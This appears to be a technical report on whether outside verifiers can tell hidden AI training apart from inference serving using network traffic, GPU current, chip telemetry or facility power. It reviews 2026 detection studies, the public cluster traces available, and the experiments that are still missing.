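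In fine-tuning, by contrast, power rose and fell rapidly after about three minutes of loading, as the GPUs alternated between computing and exchanging data. The swings became more pronounced with more servers. The job also stopped every 48 steps to evaluate the model. In a second workload, which trained an image generator on 16 servers, total power moved between about 12 and 48 kW during such evaluations. These swings came from inference within a training job, because the evaluations generated images.

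Measurements collected by Mughees and colleagues follow a similar pattern, with GPU power falling repeatedly during training and rising in irregular bursts during inference. When a large training job synchronizes or writes a checkpoint, a facility's power draw can fall within seconds from nearly full load toward an idle level of 20 to 25%.

None of this shows how regular a large service's network traffic is. Vercellino and colleagues' serving tests used one server, so the model sent nothing over the scale-out network, and the sudden drops could have different causes from those that would interrupt a 144-chip decode replica. In training, how power relates to traffic also depends on the software. Chips that communicate while they compute, as DeepSeek says its chips do, keep drawing power during an exchange, so a power meter might miss a burst that a network monitor would record.

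### Daily demand

DeepSeek published server counts for its V3 and R1 services over the 24 hours from noon Beijing time on February 27, 2025. According to the overview reprinted by Atlas Cloud, the services used an average of 226.75 servers, or 82% of the peak of 278. Each server had eight H800 GPUs. Demand was high during the day and low at night, when DeepSeek moved servers to research and training.

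This freed 1,230 server-hours, or 9,840 GPU-hours, compared with running 278 servers all day. That is less than 0.4% of the GPU-hours used for DeepSeek-V3's main training run, but enough for many smaller experiments.

These are counts of servers, and network traffic may have followed a different curve. If DeepSeek sent the same number of requests to each active server all day, total serving traffic would rise and fall with the count while traffic on any one server stayed constant. A monitor on a server that switched from serving to training in the evening might record no drop, because training sends data at a similar rate. The inspector could look for a change in pattern when the server switches, such as new groups of chips or the first exchange of gradients.

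Demand for training, like demand for serving, can follow a daily cycle. Vercellino and colleagues used their power measurements to simulate two data centers over a year. The first served models, with requests based on records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Requests increased after 9 a.m., decreased after 10 p.m., and were highest from Monday to Friday. In the second, customers ran training and fine-tuning jobs, with start times based on records from the Shanghai AI Lab. Job submissions increased after 8 a.m. and peaked after 4 p.m.

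| | Serving | Training and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the simulated data center | 1 MW | 10 MW |
| Peak power relative to average, at 40% utilization | 2.04 | 2.06 |
| Peak power relative to average, at 80% utilization | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| Source of the daily pattern | Azure requests | Job records from Shanghai AI Lab |

The two columns are almost the same, because researchers who start jobs follow working hours much as users do. At 80% utilization, both data centers were often full, and the daily pattern weakened.

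Unlike this mixture of short jobs, a single large training run keeps thousands of chips near full power day and night, for days or months. A flat load over several days is therefore some evidence against an interactive service, but it fits an offline batch job as well as it fits training.

### Irregular inference and long batch jobs

Network engineers often call training synchronized and inference irregular. The draft by Calabria and colleagues describes training as exchanging data at "predictable intervals" and inference as producing "bursty" traffic that has to arrive quickly. It covers how to test network equipment in a laboratory and presents no recordings of either workload.

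The draft describes KV transfers as event-driven but traffic between experts as periodic, with one dispatch per MoE layer in every forward pass. It also includes a test in which both kinds of traffic share the same links. These details support a narrower contrast between training and serving, which applies well to gradient exchanges and KV transfers but not to expert traffic, which accounts for most of what DeepSeek's serving replicas send between servers.

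Long offline jobs further weaken the contrast between training and serving. When an operator has a model summarize or classify a hundred million stored documents, the queue never runs empty, so the load has no daily cycle and no peaks from many users arriving at once. The draft's response times for interactive services, 500 milliseconds to the first token and 50 milliseconds between tokens, do not matter either, so the operator can choose larger batches and slower steps.

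The hardest case for the inspector would be a prefill-only job, such as scoring documents cut to 4,096 tokens each. At the speed of DeepSeek's prefill servers, each chip would process about one document per second. All 32 chips of a replica would exchange equal amounts of data in every layer and start the next batch together. This would produce large transfers in a steady cycle of about 1 Hz, which is in the middle of the range that Kimpson and colleagues use for training steps.

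Two differences would remain. The replicas would not exchange gradients, and nothing would require them to start their batches at the same moment. If the operator ran 50 such replicas, small differences in speed would soon put them out of sync, whereas a training run synchronizes its replicas at the end of every step. An operator could still synchronize the serving replicas by making the faster ones wait, so alignment alone would not prove that the job was training.

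Training can also be irregular. In reinforcement learning, the training machines may have to wait for the longest answers to finish before they can update the weights, so the time between updates varies with the length of those answers.

### How often a monitor has to take readings

Hourly server counts or power readings are enough to show the daily cycle, and one-minute counters add little beyond that. To time training steps of unknown length, the inspector would need at least three or four readings per second. She would need about 50 per second for decode steps and about 5,000 for the exchanges within a layer. The counter has to support such fast readings, and if she wants to know which chips' traffic rises and falls together, the clocks of different ports have to agree to within a fraction of a millisecond. Storage is a lesser obstacle, since an eight-byte reading 5,000 times per second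 comes to 40 KB/s per port, or 3.5 GB per day.

Vercellino and colleagues took readings every 0.1 seconds, which is often enough to resolve training steps but not decode steps at 20 to 22 Hz. The lack of an obvious rhythm in their serving data is therefore not evidence that decode lacks one.

Taking readings too slowly can also create a false rhythm. A meter that takes a momentary reading exactly ten times per second records a 21 Hz decode beat as a 1 Hz beat, which could be mistaken for training. A byte counter is less prone to this error because it adds up everything sent between two readings, which averages out most of the fast beat. But a false rhythm can also help a detector. Kimpson and colleagues, who search for the training cadence in simulated power data, found two readings per second sufficient even though their fastest runs have 1.5 steps per second. This is probably because such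 a run still produces a visible beat in the readings, at a false frequency of 0.5 Hz.

Records of individual transfers, like those Jiang and colleagues used, avoid much of this problem because each one includes a start time and a duration. They also show the sender and recipient, so the inspector could measure the cadence of each group of chips separately and check whether different groups pause together. Switches must copy packets to produce these records, which uses more network resources than reading a counter.

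## Experiments that classify workloads as training or inference

Five studies from 2026 tested whether a verifier can recognize training from outside the software, using network counters, electric current, the chips' built-in telemetry or the power draw of a whole facility. They report detection rates or accuracies of at least 96%. But none tested a model served across several nodes, so these scores are weak evidence about the serving layouts whose traffic most resembles training.

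### Network traffic between two nodes

Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran the only one of these tests that used network traffic. They used two Azure servers with two A100 GPUs each, connected by a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. For training, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3.7-billion-parameter MoE model, using fully sharded data parallelism across all four GPUs. Traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 GB/s for both models. For inference, they served Llama 2 70B with vLLM and measured about 10 KB/s, with brief spikes when requests arrived.

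According to the methods section, this inference test ran on a single node, although it appears as "distributed inference" in a figure caption. The model's weights need 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, which fits in the node's 160 GB of memory. The two chips could therefore exchange partial results inside the node, and little besides requests and answers had to cross the network. The experiment compared training on two nodes with inference on one.

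A rough calculation shows how much the layout matters. In the text test, the service received one query every two seconds and gave answers of about 500 words, which makes some 330 tokens per second. The model has 80 layers and passes on 8,192 two-byte values per token. If the two nodes had each held half of the layers, they would have exchanged

330 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 5.4 MB/s.

With tensor parallelism over all four chips, each token would have required 160 all-reduces. The ring formula gives 3.9 MB per token in each direction, or 1.3 GB/s. The same model serving the same users would then have produced about half as much traffic as the training runs.

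Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose alarms for their cluster at 1 MB/s or 2 GB in one hour, and either layout would have set them off. Even image generation came fairly close, peaking at 700 KB/s, which would total 2.5 GB if sustained for an hour.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their models fit on one or two GPUs, while production services often use dozens of GPUs on many nodes and several forms of parallelism at once, which could lead to different results. They call it "a big unknown" whether real training or inference workloads break the assumption of a large gap.

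The test also provides no evidence about the rhythm of the traffic, because the monitor took one reading every 15 seconds and the charts show five-minute averages. Training traffic appears as a flat line, although the chips sent it in rapid bursts at close to the full speed of the link.

### Electric current of a single chip

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings at ten million readings per second: 510 of training, 170 of inference, and 250 of other computing tasks or an idle chip. The training and inference recordings cover 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. The verifier could own such a probe, and so would not have to depend on the operator's readings.

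The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It first separates AI from other work and then training from inference. On models not used to build it, it was correct 97% of the time, whereas always guessing "training" would have been correct 55% of the time. It relies mainly on the shape of the fluctuations, and its accuracy was still 95% with only 38,000 readings per second.

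Training was easiest to identify when the chip updated the model's weights at the end of a step. Memory bandwidth limits this update, so the chip draws less power than in the forward and backward passes. This is promising for larger systems, because every chip in a training run has to update its share of the weights, regardless of what it exchanges with other chips.

The set-up differs from production serving. The inference recordings contain only forward passes over sequences of 512 tokens, as in prefill, at the same batch size as in training. This makes the two workloads harder to tell apart, since prefill resembles training more than decode does, but the study has no recordings of decode. It also uses a single GPU, which never waits for a network. In a DeepSeek decode replica, chips exchange tokens in 58 layers per step, and any time they spend waiting could also lower their power draw.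 It is unclear whether a classifier would confuse these pauses with a weight update.

The researchers also made sure that every training recording contained a complete update. In the Llama 3.1 405B run, where each step took 6.2 seconds, a five-second recording would miss the update about a fifth of the time. For DeepSeek-V3, where each step took about 20 seconds, a recording of that length would miss the update at least three quarters of the time. A verifier could solve this by recording for longer.

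A later test suggests that the 97% depends heavily on which examples of inference are used. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded real decode and prefill on an H200 and applied two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One labeled 2.4% of the prefill windows as training. The other, which had also learned from examples of disguised training, labeled all of them as training, so it would have constantly flagged a service that ran only prefill. Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters and the recording equipment worked differently, so this was not an entirely fair test of the classifiers.

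Kimpson also tried an approach that needs no examples of training. The verifier records the operator's declared work, and a monitor raises an alarm whenever the current differs from those recordings. When the recordings covered decode, prefill and idling, the monitor flagged all of the openly run training in the development data. It raised no false alarms in 0.475 hours of decode on the test day, and one in 8.35 hours of idling. Because the decode test was so short, its result is statistically compatible with up to 6.3 false alarms per hour.

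The method's results depend on how well the reference covers the declared workloads. When Kimpson left prefill out of the reference, the monitor flagged 100% of the prefill. In a smaller check, the monitor used a reference taken from about four minutes of one decode run and flagged 29% of the decode recorded on other days. An operator who serves many models in many layouts would have to declare and record each of them, and the study did not test how much work that would be. An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, which may have nothing to do with training.

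### Telemetry from up to eight chips

NVIDIA GPUs report their utilization, memory use, power, temperature, clock speeds and traffic over PCIe, the link to the server's processor. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine such counters once per second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Their random forest classified 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly. It correctly labeled 98.9% of the training windows and mislabeled 3.06% of the others as training.

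That error rate would be a burden in a large service. DeepSeek used an average of about 1,800 GPUs to serve V3 and R1. At the same error rate, the classifier would produce about 160,000 false alarms per day there, or 88 per GPU. The errors probably cluster in certain workloads, and a verifier could require several suspicious windows in a row before acting. Even so, the verifier would need to know how often the classifier fails on the specific service being monitored.

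This study tested the models closest to those used in production. The inference runs included DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and some training runs split models of 7 to 70 billion parameters across a server's GPUs. However, every run used a single server with at most eight GPUs, so all expert traffic stayed inside it. The researchers also list serving many users at once as a gap in their tests.

They write that the classifier learned to recognize the NVLink traffic of sharded training. None of the nine counters measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier can at most have recognized its effect on other readings, such as power or utilization. The result therefore doesn't show that a network monitor could tell training from inference.

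Rahman and Tajdari also examined a simpler criterion, arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs per byte it reads from memory. Of the 286 non-training configurations they tested, 101 (35%) fell within the training range. Language-model prefill matched training almost exactly in one number format, while decode remained limited by memory. Because of this overlap, their classifier also considers how the readings change over time.

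Wide expert parallelism could reduce the difference between decode and training. The decode tests in this comparison used small GPT-2 models. In DeepSeek's 144-chip replica, each expert processes about nine times as many tokens per step as it would in a 16-chip replica, which raises the arithmetic intensity of the expert layers but not of attention.

A verifier would also need protected hardware to trust these readings, because the operator controls the software that reports them.

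### A line tracker for facility power

A power meter on a building's supply cable could monitor thousands of chips at once. Kimpson and colleagues simulated such a meter in facilities where one large job takes 90% of each facility's AI load and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The detector has to classify the large job as training or inference.

Training makes facility power rise and fall once per step, but the length of a step drifts. The detector therefore follows a frequency that can move slowly, using a method called a Viterbi line tracker:

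1. It cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. For each frame, it measures the strength of the fluctuations at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. It divides each strength by the median of its frame and takes the logarithm. The result, L, is high if one frequency stands out from the others.
4. It chooses one frequency per frame so that the values of L add up to as much as possible, with a penalty for jumps from one frame to the next.

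The score of the best path is

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ],

where N is the number of frames, kⱼ the position of the chosen frequency in frame j, and λ the penalty for moving one position, which the researchers set to 1. Random noise also has a strongest frequency in each frame, but it jumps around, so a path through it either pays many penalties or misses the peaks. In one example, an inference recording scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

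With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of recordings, the tracker detected every training run when the step frequency drifted by no more than 0.4 Hz (one standard deviation). With a drift of 1.5 Hz, it detected 96%. The detection rate of a simpler test for a fixed frequency fell from 98% to 59% with a drift of 0.1 Hz.

A 1% error rate per five minutes amounts to about three false alarms a day. When the researchers combined the scores over a whole day, only 3 of 2,000 simulated days without a large training run led to an alarm.

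#### The assumption about decode

All of these false-alarm rates depend on how the simulation represents inference. Kimpson and colleagues argue that decode has no characteristic frequency because the serving software changes the batch at every step. They model decode power as random noise between 0.1 and 4 Hz, and prefill as short pulses at random times, on average one every 12.5 seconds. They chose the strength of these fluctuations themselves and did not check the model against measurements.

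Other work gives the assumption some support. *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* (2026), a study of how scheduling affects the power draw of inference, attributes changes in serving load to differences between requests rather than to synchronized phases of computation. But the chips within a replica depend on one another. In *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of measured GPU power data, a 14-billion-parameter model is served on up to four H100s, whose power draw rises and falls together. *From Servers to Sites* (2026), which models serving power from measurements, finds that a facility's load depends on how prefill, decode and idle periods line up across devices. Random noise is therefore a more plausible model for hundreds of small replicas than for a few large ones.

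At DeepSeek's speed, decode repeats at 20 to 22 Hz, far above the tracker's band. But the standard meter in the simulation takes 20 instantaneous readings per second, so a 21 Hz signal would appear as a false 1 Hz signal in the middle of the band. Averaging each reading over half a second would remove about 97% of the false signal, and the tracker still worked with that much averaging.

Prefill is harder to dismiss, because a batch can take 0.3 to 1.2 seconds and many of the corresponding frequencies lie within the band. Kimpson and colleagues note that servers dedicated to prefill, or offline batch jobs, may produce a cycle like that of training, but they did not simulate either case.

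The researchers simulated five periodic loads that train no model, including an inference service whose load rises and falls at 0.9 Hz, a non-AI program with a similar cycle, and an oscillating power controller. Three classifiers that had perfectly separated ordinary training from ordinary inference labeled each of these loads as training in at least 97% of recordings. On a real A100, the chip's own power management caused oscillations at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz. The tracker thus detects a regular cycle, whatever produces it. The researchers suggest that verifiers keep a list of known oscillations for each facility, as physicists do when they search for gravitational waves.

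#### Training steps outside the band

The band from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz covers steps that last between 0.6 and 3.3 seconds. The 6.2-second step of Llama 3.1 405B corresponds to 0.16 Hz, and DeepSeek-V3's step of about 20 seconds to 0.05 Hz. Both frequencies are below the band, so the 96% detection rate does not apply to either run. These runs are not obvious exceptions. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), a study of how training affects power grids, covers steps of 1 to 10 seconds, or 0.1 to 1 Hz.

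The tracker might still detect some slow runs, because a cycle with abrupt changes also contains multiples of its basic frequency. For Llama, twice the basic frequency would be 0.32 Hz, just inside the band, but the study did not test this.

Extending the band to lower frequencies would be more reliable, but Kimpson and colleagues say this requires longer frames. A 16-second frame contains eight cycles of their slowest simulated run. A frame would have to last 50 seconds to capture eight cycles of the Llama run, and 36 overlapping frames would take about 15 minutes. The same number of frames would take about 50 minutes for DeepSeek-V3. That is a small delay for a weeks-long run, although other slow changes in a facility's load could then cause false alarms.

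### Which results apply to wide expert parallelism

| Study | Signal | Hardware | Workloads | Result | Serving across several nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Network traffic | 4 A100s in 2 nodes | Fine-tuning; text, image and video generation | 2–3 GB/s for training, 10 KB/s for text | No |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Electric current | 1 H200 | Training, prefill-style inference, non-AI work | 97% accuracy | No |
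| Rahman and Tajdari | On-chip telemetry | 9 GPU types, up to 8 GPUs in 1 node | Training, inference, non-AI work | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false positives | No |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Facility power | Simulation | One large job among small training jobs | At least 96% detection, 1% false alarms | Not modeled |
| Kimpson | Electric current | 1 H200 | Training, decode, prefill, idling, non-AI work | No false alarms in 0.475 hours of decode | No |

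The 100,000-fold or greater gap in network traffic applies to services in which each replica fits inside the boundary that the verifier monitors, such as a model on one server. It does not carry over to DeepSeek's decode replicas, where a chip sends about 18 GB/s to other servers, more than either training run on the two-node cluster.

Results about the weight update are the most likely to hold on a larger system, because the update takes place on the chip itself and serving has no equivalent. The rate at which a classifier catches training may therefore hold up fairly well. There is much less reason to expect the same of the false-alarm rate, since no classifier has been tested on a chip that decodes while it waits for experts on other servers. Kimpson's result with prefill shows that an unfamiliar form of inference can raise this rate from a few percent to 100%.

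The line tracker could work in a facility with many independent decode replicas, because their fluctuations partly cancel out. A large prefill pool working through a queue of documents is likely to cause false alarms, particularly if its replicas run in sync.

Deliberate disguise lowered detection in several of these studies, though it can cost the operator a lot of speed or extra computation.

### The missing experiment

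A direct test would train and serve the same MoE model on the same chips, with its experts spread over several servers in both cases. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real multi-GPU training with an external meter, but write that they lack the hardware. Such a study would also need to include these forms of serving:

- Decode with wide expert parallelism, at low, changing and full load.
- Prefill for interactive users on separate machines, with KV caches sent to the decode machines.
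- A prefill-only batch job with documents of equal length, as the case most likely to resemble training.
- A dense model with tensor parallelism across two nodes, to include all-reduces between servers.

The training runs should include ordinary pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with steps lasting from one second to at least 20 seconds. Adding multi-node scientific computing, such as a weather simulation, would show whether a detector responds to synchronized work in general.

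The smallest useful cluster would have about 64 GPUs in eight servers connected by InfiniBand, enough for two replicas of 32 GPUs each, the size of DeepSeek's prefill groups. Two replicas are necessary because the gradient exchange between them is the main difference between training and inference. An NVL72 rack would be unsuitable because the expert traffic could stay on its internal links. Training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter with common settings, so 32 GPUs with 80 GB each could train a model of at most 160 billion parameters, and in practice a smaller one. Zeng and colleagues have trained MoE models on 64 H800s. A second test with two replicas of 144 GPUs each would match DeepSeek's later decode layout.

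**Sensors.** All of the sensors should record at the same time, with synchronized clocks:

- Byte counters on every scale-out port, with about 5,000 readings per second, to capture the exchanges within a layer.
- Records of individual transfers, with sender and recipient.
- A current probe on at least one GPU per server.
- A power meter on every rack, with at least 50 readings per second.
- The chips' own telemetry, once per second.

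The researchers could then calculate error rates for each sensor alone and in combination, and discard some readings to find the slowest sampling rate that still works. They could also use the transfer records to check whether the tool that Jiang and colleagues built for training clusters misclassifies a whole service as a single large training run when KV transfers connect the service's replicas.

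Experiments should report false alarms per week separately for each form of serving, because an average could hide that a classifier works on decode but always fails on prefill. They should also test the classifier on models and serving layouts that were absent from its training data, with the alarm threshold fixed in advance.

The recordings have to be much longer than those in the existing studies. If a monitor raises no alarm in T hours, the true false-alarm rate is below about 3/T per hour with 95% confidence, which is how 0.475 hours of decode gives the limit of 6.3 per hour. Showing that a form of serving causes less than one false alarm per week would take 504 hours, or three weeks, without an alarm. On 64 GPUs, that is about 32,000 GPU-hours, 1.2% of what DeepSeek used for the main training run of V3.

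The same rule applies to missed training. About 300 independent training recordings without a miss would show that the detector misses fewer than 1%. Recordings from the same run are not independent, so the researchers would have to vary the model, batch size and layout instead of splitting one long run into 300 recordings.

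## Public traces from production clusters

Researchers who can't get 64 GPUs for such an experiment can't use published logs instead to build a classifier that tells training from serving by network traffic, because the logs don't record how much data the servers sent each other. Companies and universities have released logs of more than a billion requests to language models, which record when users sent prompts and how long the prompts were. Cluster operators have released logs of hundreds of thousands of jobs, which record how many chips each job used and for how long.

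### What the records have to contain

A classifier learns from whatever differs between its two sets of examples. If the examples of training come from one company's chips and the examples of serving from another's, it can get every answer right by recognizing the chips. Both sets must therefore contain recordings of the same signal, made on comparable hardware at the same known sampling rate, and every recording needs a reliable label.

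Rahman and Tajdari trained their telemetry classifier on one type of GPU and tested it on another. Accuracy stayed above 90% between data-center GPUs, but it often fell below 50%, worse than guessing, when they trained the classifier on a laptop or desktop GPU and tested it on data-center GPUs. Their 445,310 labeled readings include no network traffic. They published the code for their workloads, so someone with a larger cluster could run the same programs and record the network traffic.

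The public power measurements by Vercellino and colleagues meet all the requirements for one signal, power. They cover training, fine-tuning and serving on the same H100s. NVIDIA documents an error of about 5% in its GPU power readings. The data cannot be used to study wide expert parallelism, because the served model ran on a single server.

### Logs of requests

Microsoft has published two widely used request logs from its Azure cloud. The first is a sample from two services on November 11, 2023. The second, *Add Azure LLM Inference Dataset 2024*, covers several services from May 10 to 19, 2024. Vercellino and colleagues count more than 44 million requests in it. Each row of either log records only the time of the request, the number of tokens in the prompt and the number of tokens generated. For privacy reasons, Microsoft could not see the prompts.

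*BurstGPT* (2025) covers a longer period, with 10.31 million requests to regional Azure OpenAI services over 213 days. It also records failed requests and whether each request came from a chat or a program. Moonshot AI has released a log of requests to Mooncake, with arrival times and prompt lengths.

The largest sets are newer. In *FineServe*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) published four months of requests to a global marketplace for computing power with about 10,000 GPUs on more than 4,000 machines. The log has 1.48 billion requests to 57 models and gives each model's size and whether it is dense or MoE. They report that Alibaba's ServeGen draws on 3.54 billion requests to 12 models, also over four months, to generate artificial requests that imitate different types of customer.

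These logs are good evidence of how demand varies. Requests to the FineServe platform had no pronounced daily cycle, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its users being spread around the world. A flat load over several days is therefore weaker evidence against an interactive service than it seemed from DeepSeek's server counts. Demand was uneven over shorter periods, with the busiest 5% of seconds accounting for 9.5 to 18% of an hour's requests, depending on the type of model and the time of day. The load in those seconds was about two to four times the average. Traffic between servers would probably vary less, because a busy service queues some requests.

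### Logs of jobs

The Acme trace from the Shanghai AI Laboratory lists 880,000 jobs over six months of 2023, including pre-training, fine-tuning and inference. *LM-SimBench* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares public datasets and describes Acme's contents as scheduler logs, resource monitoring, timing and failures on A100 GPUs, all at the level of whole jobs. The trace has the job labels a classifier needs, but job-level records don't show which servers exchanged data or at what point in a training step. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on 16 chips, the two servers exchange either 1 MB or 315 MB per decode step, depending on the layout, but the job log entry could be the same for both layouts.

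Alibaba has published several traces of its GPU clusters. The best known, which *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) dates to 2021, covers two months of jobs on 6,500 GPUs. A trace from 2025 contains 23,871 entries from 156 inference services, but each entry records the start of a new copy of a service, not a user request.

*IA-MoE* (2026), a study of MoE inference, treats service copies in the 2025 trace as user requests. The researchers selected copies that run only on ordinary processors, kept only entries at least 1,000 time units apart, and divided all times by 1,000. That left 838 "requests" over about 44 minutes, never more than one per second. The study reports no obvious long-term peaks or troughs, but the minimum spacing had already removed any bursts.

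MIT has also released data from its Supercloud cluster, which researchers have used to forecast electricity demand over short periods.

| Dataset | Operator | Recorded | Workload | One record per | Fields | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure 2023 | Microsoft | Nov. 2023 | Serving | Request | Time, prompt tokens, generated tokens | 1 day |
| Azure 2024 | Microsoft | May 2024 | Serving | Request | Same | 9 days, 44 million requests |
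| BurstGPT | Microsoft | Published 2025 | Serving | Request | Time, token counts, chat or program, failures | 213 days, 10.31 million requests |
| Mooncake | Moonshot AI | Published by 2026 | Serving | Request | Time, prompt length | Sample |
| ServeGen | Alibaba | Published by 2026 | Serving | Artificial request | Time, token counts | Based on 4 months |
| FineServe | PPIO | Published 2026 | Serving | Request | Time, token counts, type and size of model | 4 months, 1.48 billion requests |
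| Acme | Shanghai AI Laboratory | March–Aug. 2023 | Training and inference | Job | Scheduling, resource use, failures | 6 months, 880,000 jobs |
| Alibaba GPU trace | Alibaba | Published 2021 | Mixed | Job | Timing, resource use | 2 months, 6,500 GPUs |
| Alibaba GPU trace 2025 | Alibaba | Published 2025 | Inference | Copy of a service | Start time, processor and memory needs | 23,871 entries |

Request logs have no fixed sampling rate because they gain a row whenever a user sends a prompt. Microsoft released both Azure logs under a Creative Commons license that allows any use with attribution. The other datasets have their own terms, which anyone combining them would have to check in each repository.

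### Execution traces and measured traffic

An execution trace lists the operations a program performs, including the exchanges between chips, so it gives more information about network traffic than a job log does. MLCommons, an industry group best known for its AI benchmarks, maintains a common format for such traces called Chakra. It comes with example traces and tools for collecting and replaying them, but it is not a collection of recordings from production clusters.

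Dong and colleagues have published a large set of training measurements. They trained dense and MoE models on Huawei's Ascend chips in 348 different layouts and recorded every communication event on every chip, along with computing times and memory use. The tables take up 26 GB and the raw recordings 550 GB. These were short laboratory runs. A classifier would also need recordings of serving on the same chips, which the set doesn't include. The researchers repeated some runs on NVIDIA V100s, but only for two models with fewer than two billion parameters.

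Labeled recordings of AI service traffic exist, but they come from the user's side. *MIRAGE-GenAI-2025 Dataset* contains traffic from the ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini mobile apps. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) describes recordings of encrypted connections to language models, made by sending each of 60 prompts to every model 100 times. These recordings contain the light question-and-answer traffic that an interconnect limit would let through, and none of the traffic between servers.

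A single search of preprints in 2026 found no public recording of the traffic between servers that jointly serve an MoE model. A suitable dataset may still exist, because the search could have missed it or a company could have published it in a code repository without a paper.

The closest match is a measurement by Baydamirli and Unat (2026), in *SigmaTrace*. They served DeepSeek-V3 on 16 H200s in four servers, sent it 200 prompts from a public collection of chats, and added up the bytes each server sent to each of the others. The busiest connection carried 15.9 GB, 2.15 times the average. The 12 connections, counting each direction separately, carried about 89 GB in total, or 0.44 GB per request. The text of an ordinary chat takes a few kilobytes, so the measurement supports the calculations that show heavy traffic inside a replica.

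The busiest server sent 2.13 times as much traffic as the least busy one. Unequal totals can be a sign of serving, but each server received only about 50 requests on average, so a few long ones could account for the difference. The published totals have no timestamps, so they can't show the traffic's rhythm.

Baydamirli and Unat have released the software, which can also record the time of every transfer. In a test on 128 GPUs, it slowed an all-reduce by 1.3%. A laboratory that trained and served the same model on the same servers could therefore produce the missing dataset with existing tools. An inspector could not rely on the software in the same way, because it runs on the operator's machines.

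### From a row in a log to bytes on a cable

Researchers fill the gap by simulating traffic from request logs. Ojewale did this for KV-cache transfers with the log from Mooncake. The log supplies the arrival time and the prompt length ℓ, and the simulator calculates the rest:

bytes sent = c × (ℓ − p)

bandwidth = B × (1 − g) / (1 + n)

Here c is the cache size per token, and p is the number of tokens at the start of the prompt that the decode machine has already cached. B is the link speed, g is the share of the link that other traffic uses, and n is the number of other KV transfers the prefill machine is sending over links of the same kind. The transfer time is the first result divided by the second, plus a small fixed delay.

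Ojewale works through a prompt of 32,768 tokens for Llama 3 70B, whose cache takes up about 10 GB. One decode machine is nearby, on a 50 Gb/s link, and already has half of the prompt. Another is farther away, on a 25 Gb/s link, and has 90% of it. Other traffic takes up 20% of both links, and one KV transfer is already running on the faster one, so each offers 2.5 GB/s. The simulator can therefore turn the same request into 5 GB over two seconds on one link or 1 GB over 0.4 seconds on the other. (These links are about twice as fast as the paper's own description of such a cluster allows. At the upper end of that description, the transfers would take about 4 and 0.8 seconds.)

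The choice of model and cache matters even more than the choice of link. For the same prompt, the formula gives:

| Assumption | KV cache sent between servers |
|---|---|
| Prefill and decode on the same machine | None |
| Llama 3 70B, nothing cached | 10.7 GB |
| Llama 3 70B, 90% cached | 1.1 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3, nothing cached | 2.3 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3, 90% cached | 0.23 GB |

The Azure logs are not enough to resolve any of this, because they don't show how the service was laid out or which prompts begin with the same text. Anyone replaying them has to choose what share of tokens is cached, and raising that share from zero to 90% reduces the traffic tenfold.

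The simulation also leaves out the traffic inside each replica. At the 3.7 MB per token estimated earlier, four servers running DeepSeek-V3 would exchange about 121 GB to process the whole prompt, on top of the 2.3 GB of KV cache. If one server held the whole model, there would be no such traffic between servers. Ojewale's simulator represents a decode step only by its duration, which grows with the number of requests in the batch, so it produces none of the rapid exchanges within a layer.

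Simulating those exchanges requires knowing which experts receive the tokens, which depends on the text. *MoEless* (2026), a study of MoE serving, takes arrival times and token counts from Azure but fills the requests with prompts drawn at random from other datasets. This is reasonable for comparing two serving systems under the same load but riskier for a classifier, because real users who ask about similar things at the same time may overload particular experts in a way that random prompts do not.

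Traffic timing also depends on the assumptions in Ojewale's simulator. Its decode machine waits until the whole cache has arrived, so each request causes one solid block of traffic. Mooncake itself sends the cache layer by layer, so a classifier trained on the simulated traffic might fail on the real service.

Researchers can check simulations of training against published measurements. Dong and colleagues fed measured computing times into a simulator called vTrain, which predicted the length of a training step with an average error of 1.86%, but they tested only six layouts of one small model. For serving, Ma and colleagues compared simulated KV transfers with real ones. Simulating expert traffic over time would require a recording like Baydamirli and Unat's, but with timestamps.

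### Recording approved workloads on site

Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors make their own recordings in the data center they will monitor. The operator runs its most common permitted workloads, such as serving its most popular models. For a limited time, inspectors may read the code to confirm what is running while they record power, network traffic and other signals. They build a classifier from these recordings. After that, they only compare new readings with the recorded ones, and ask to see the code again if the two differ too much.

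This meets the requirements that public datasets do not. The labels are reliable, provided the inspectors can be sure that the code they read is the code that runs. The recordings come from the same chips, software and sensors as the later monitoring, even if the operator uses chips of its own design that no outsider has tested.

Building the classifier on site also makes disguise harder. In Scher and Thiergart's example, training keeps chips 40% busy and serving keeps them 20% busy. An operator could get past a general classifier by training at half speed, which a determined state might accept. Getting past a classifier built on site would require imitating one particular model on one particular set of machines, in every signal the inspectors record. Scher and Thiergart point out that nobody tried to deceive the classifier in the earlier studies behind their optimism.

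An operator could also try to widen the target by adding unnecessary traffic to a permitted workload while the inspectors record it. The inspectors would have to look for this padding in the code, which is harder than confirming that a program serves a model.

The recordings contain no examples of the forbidden activity unless the operator agrees to run some for the inspectors. This monitor, like Kimpson's, can therefore only detect that something is unfamiliar.

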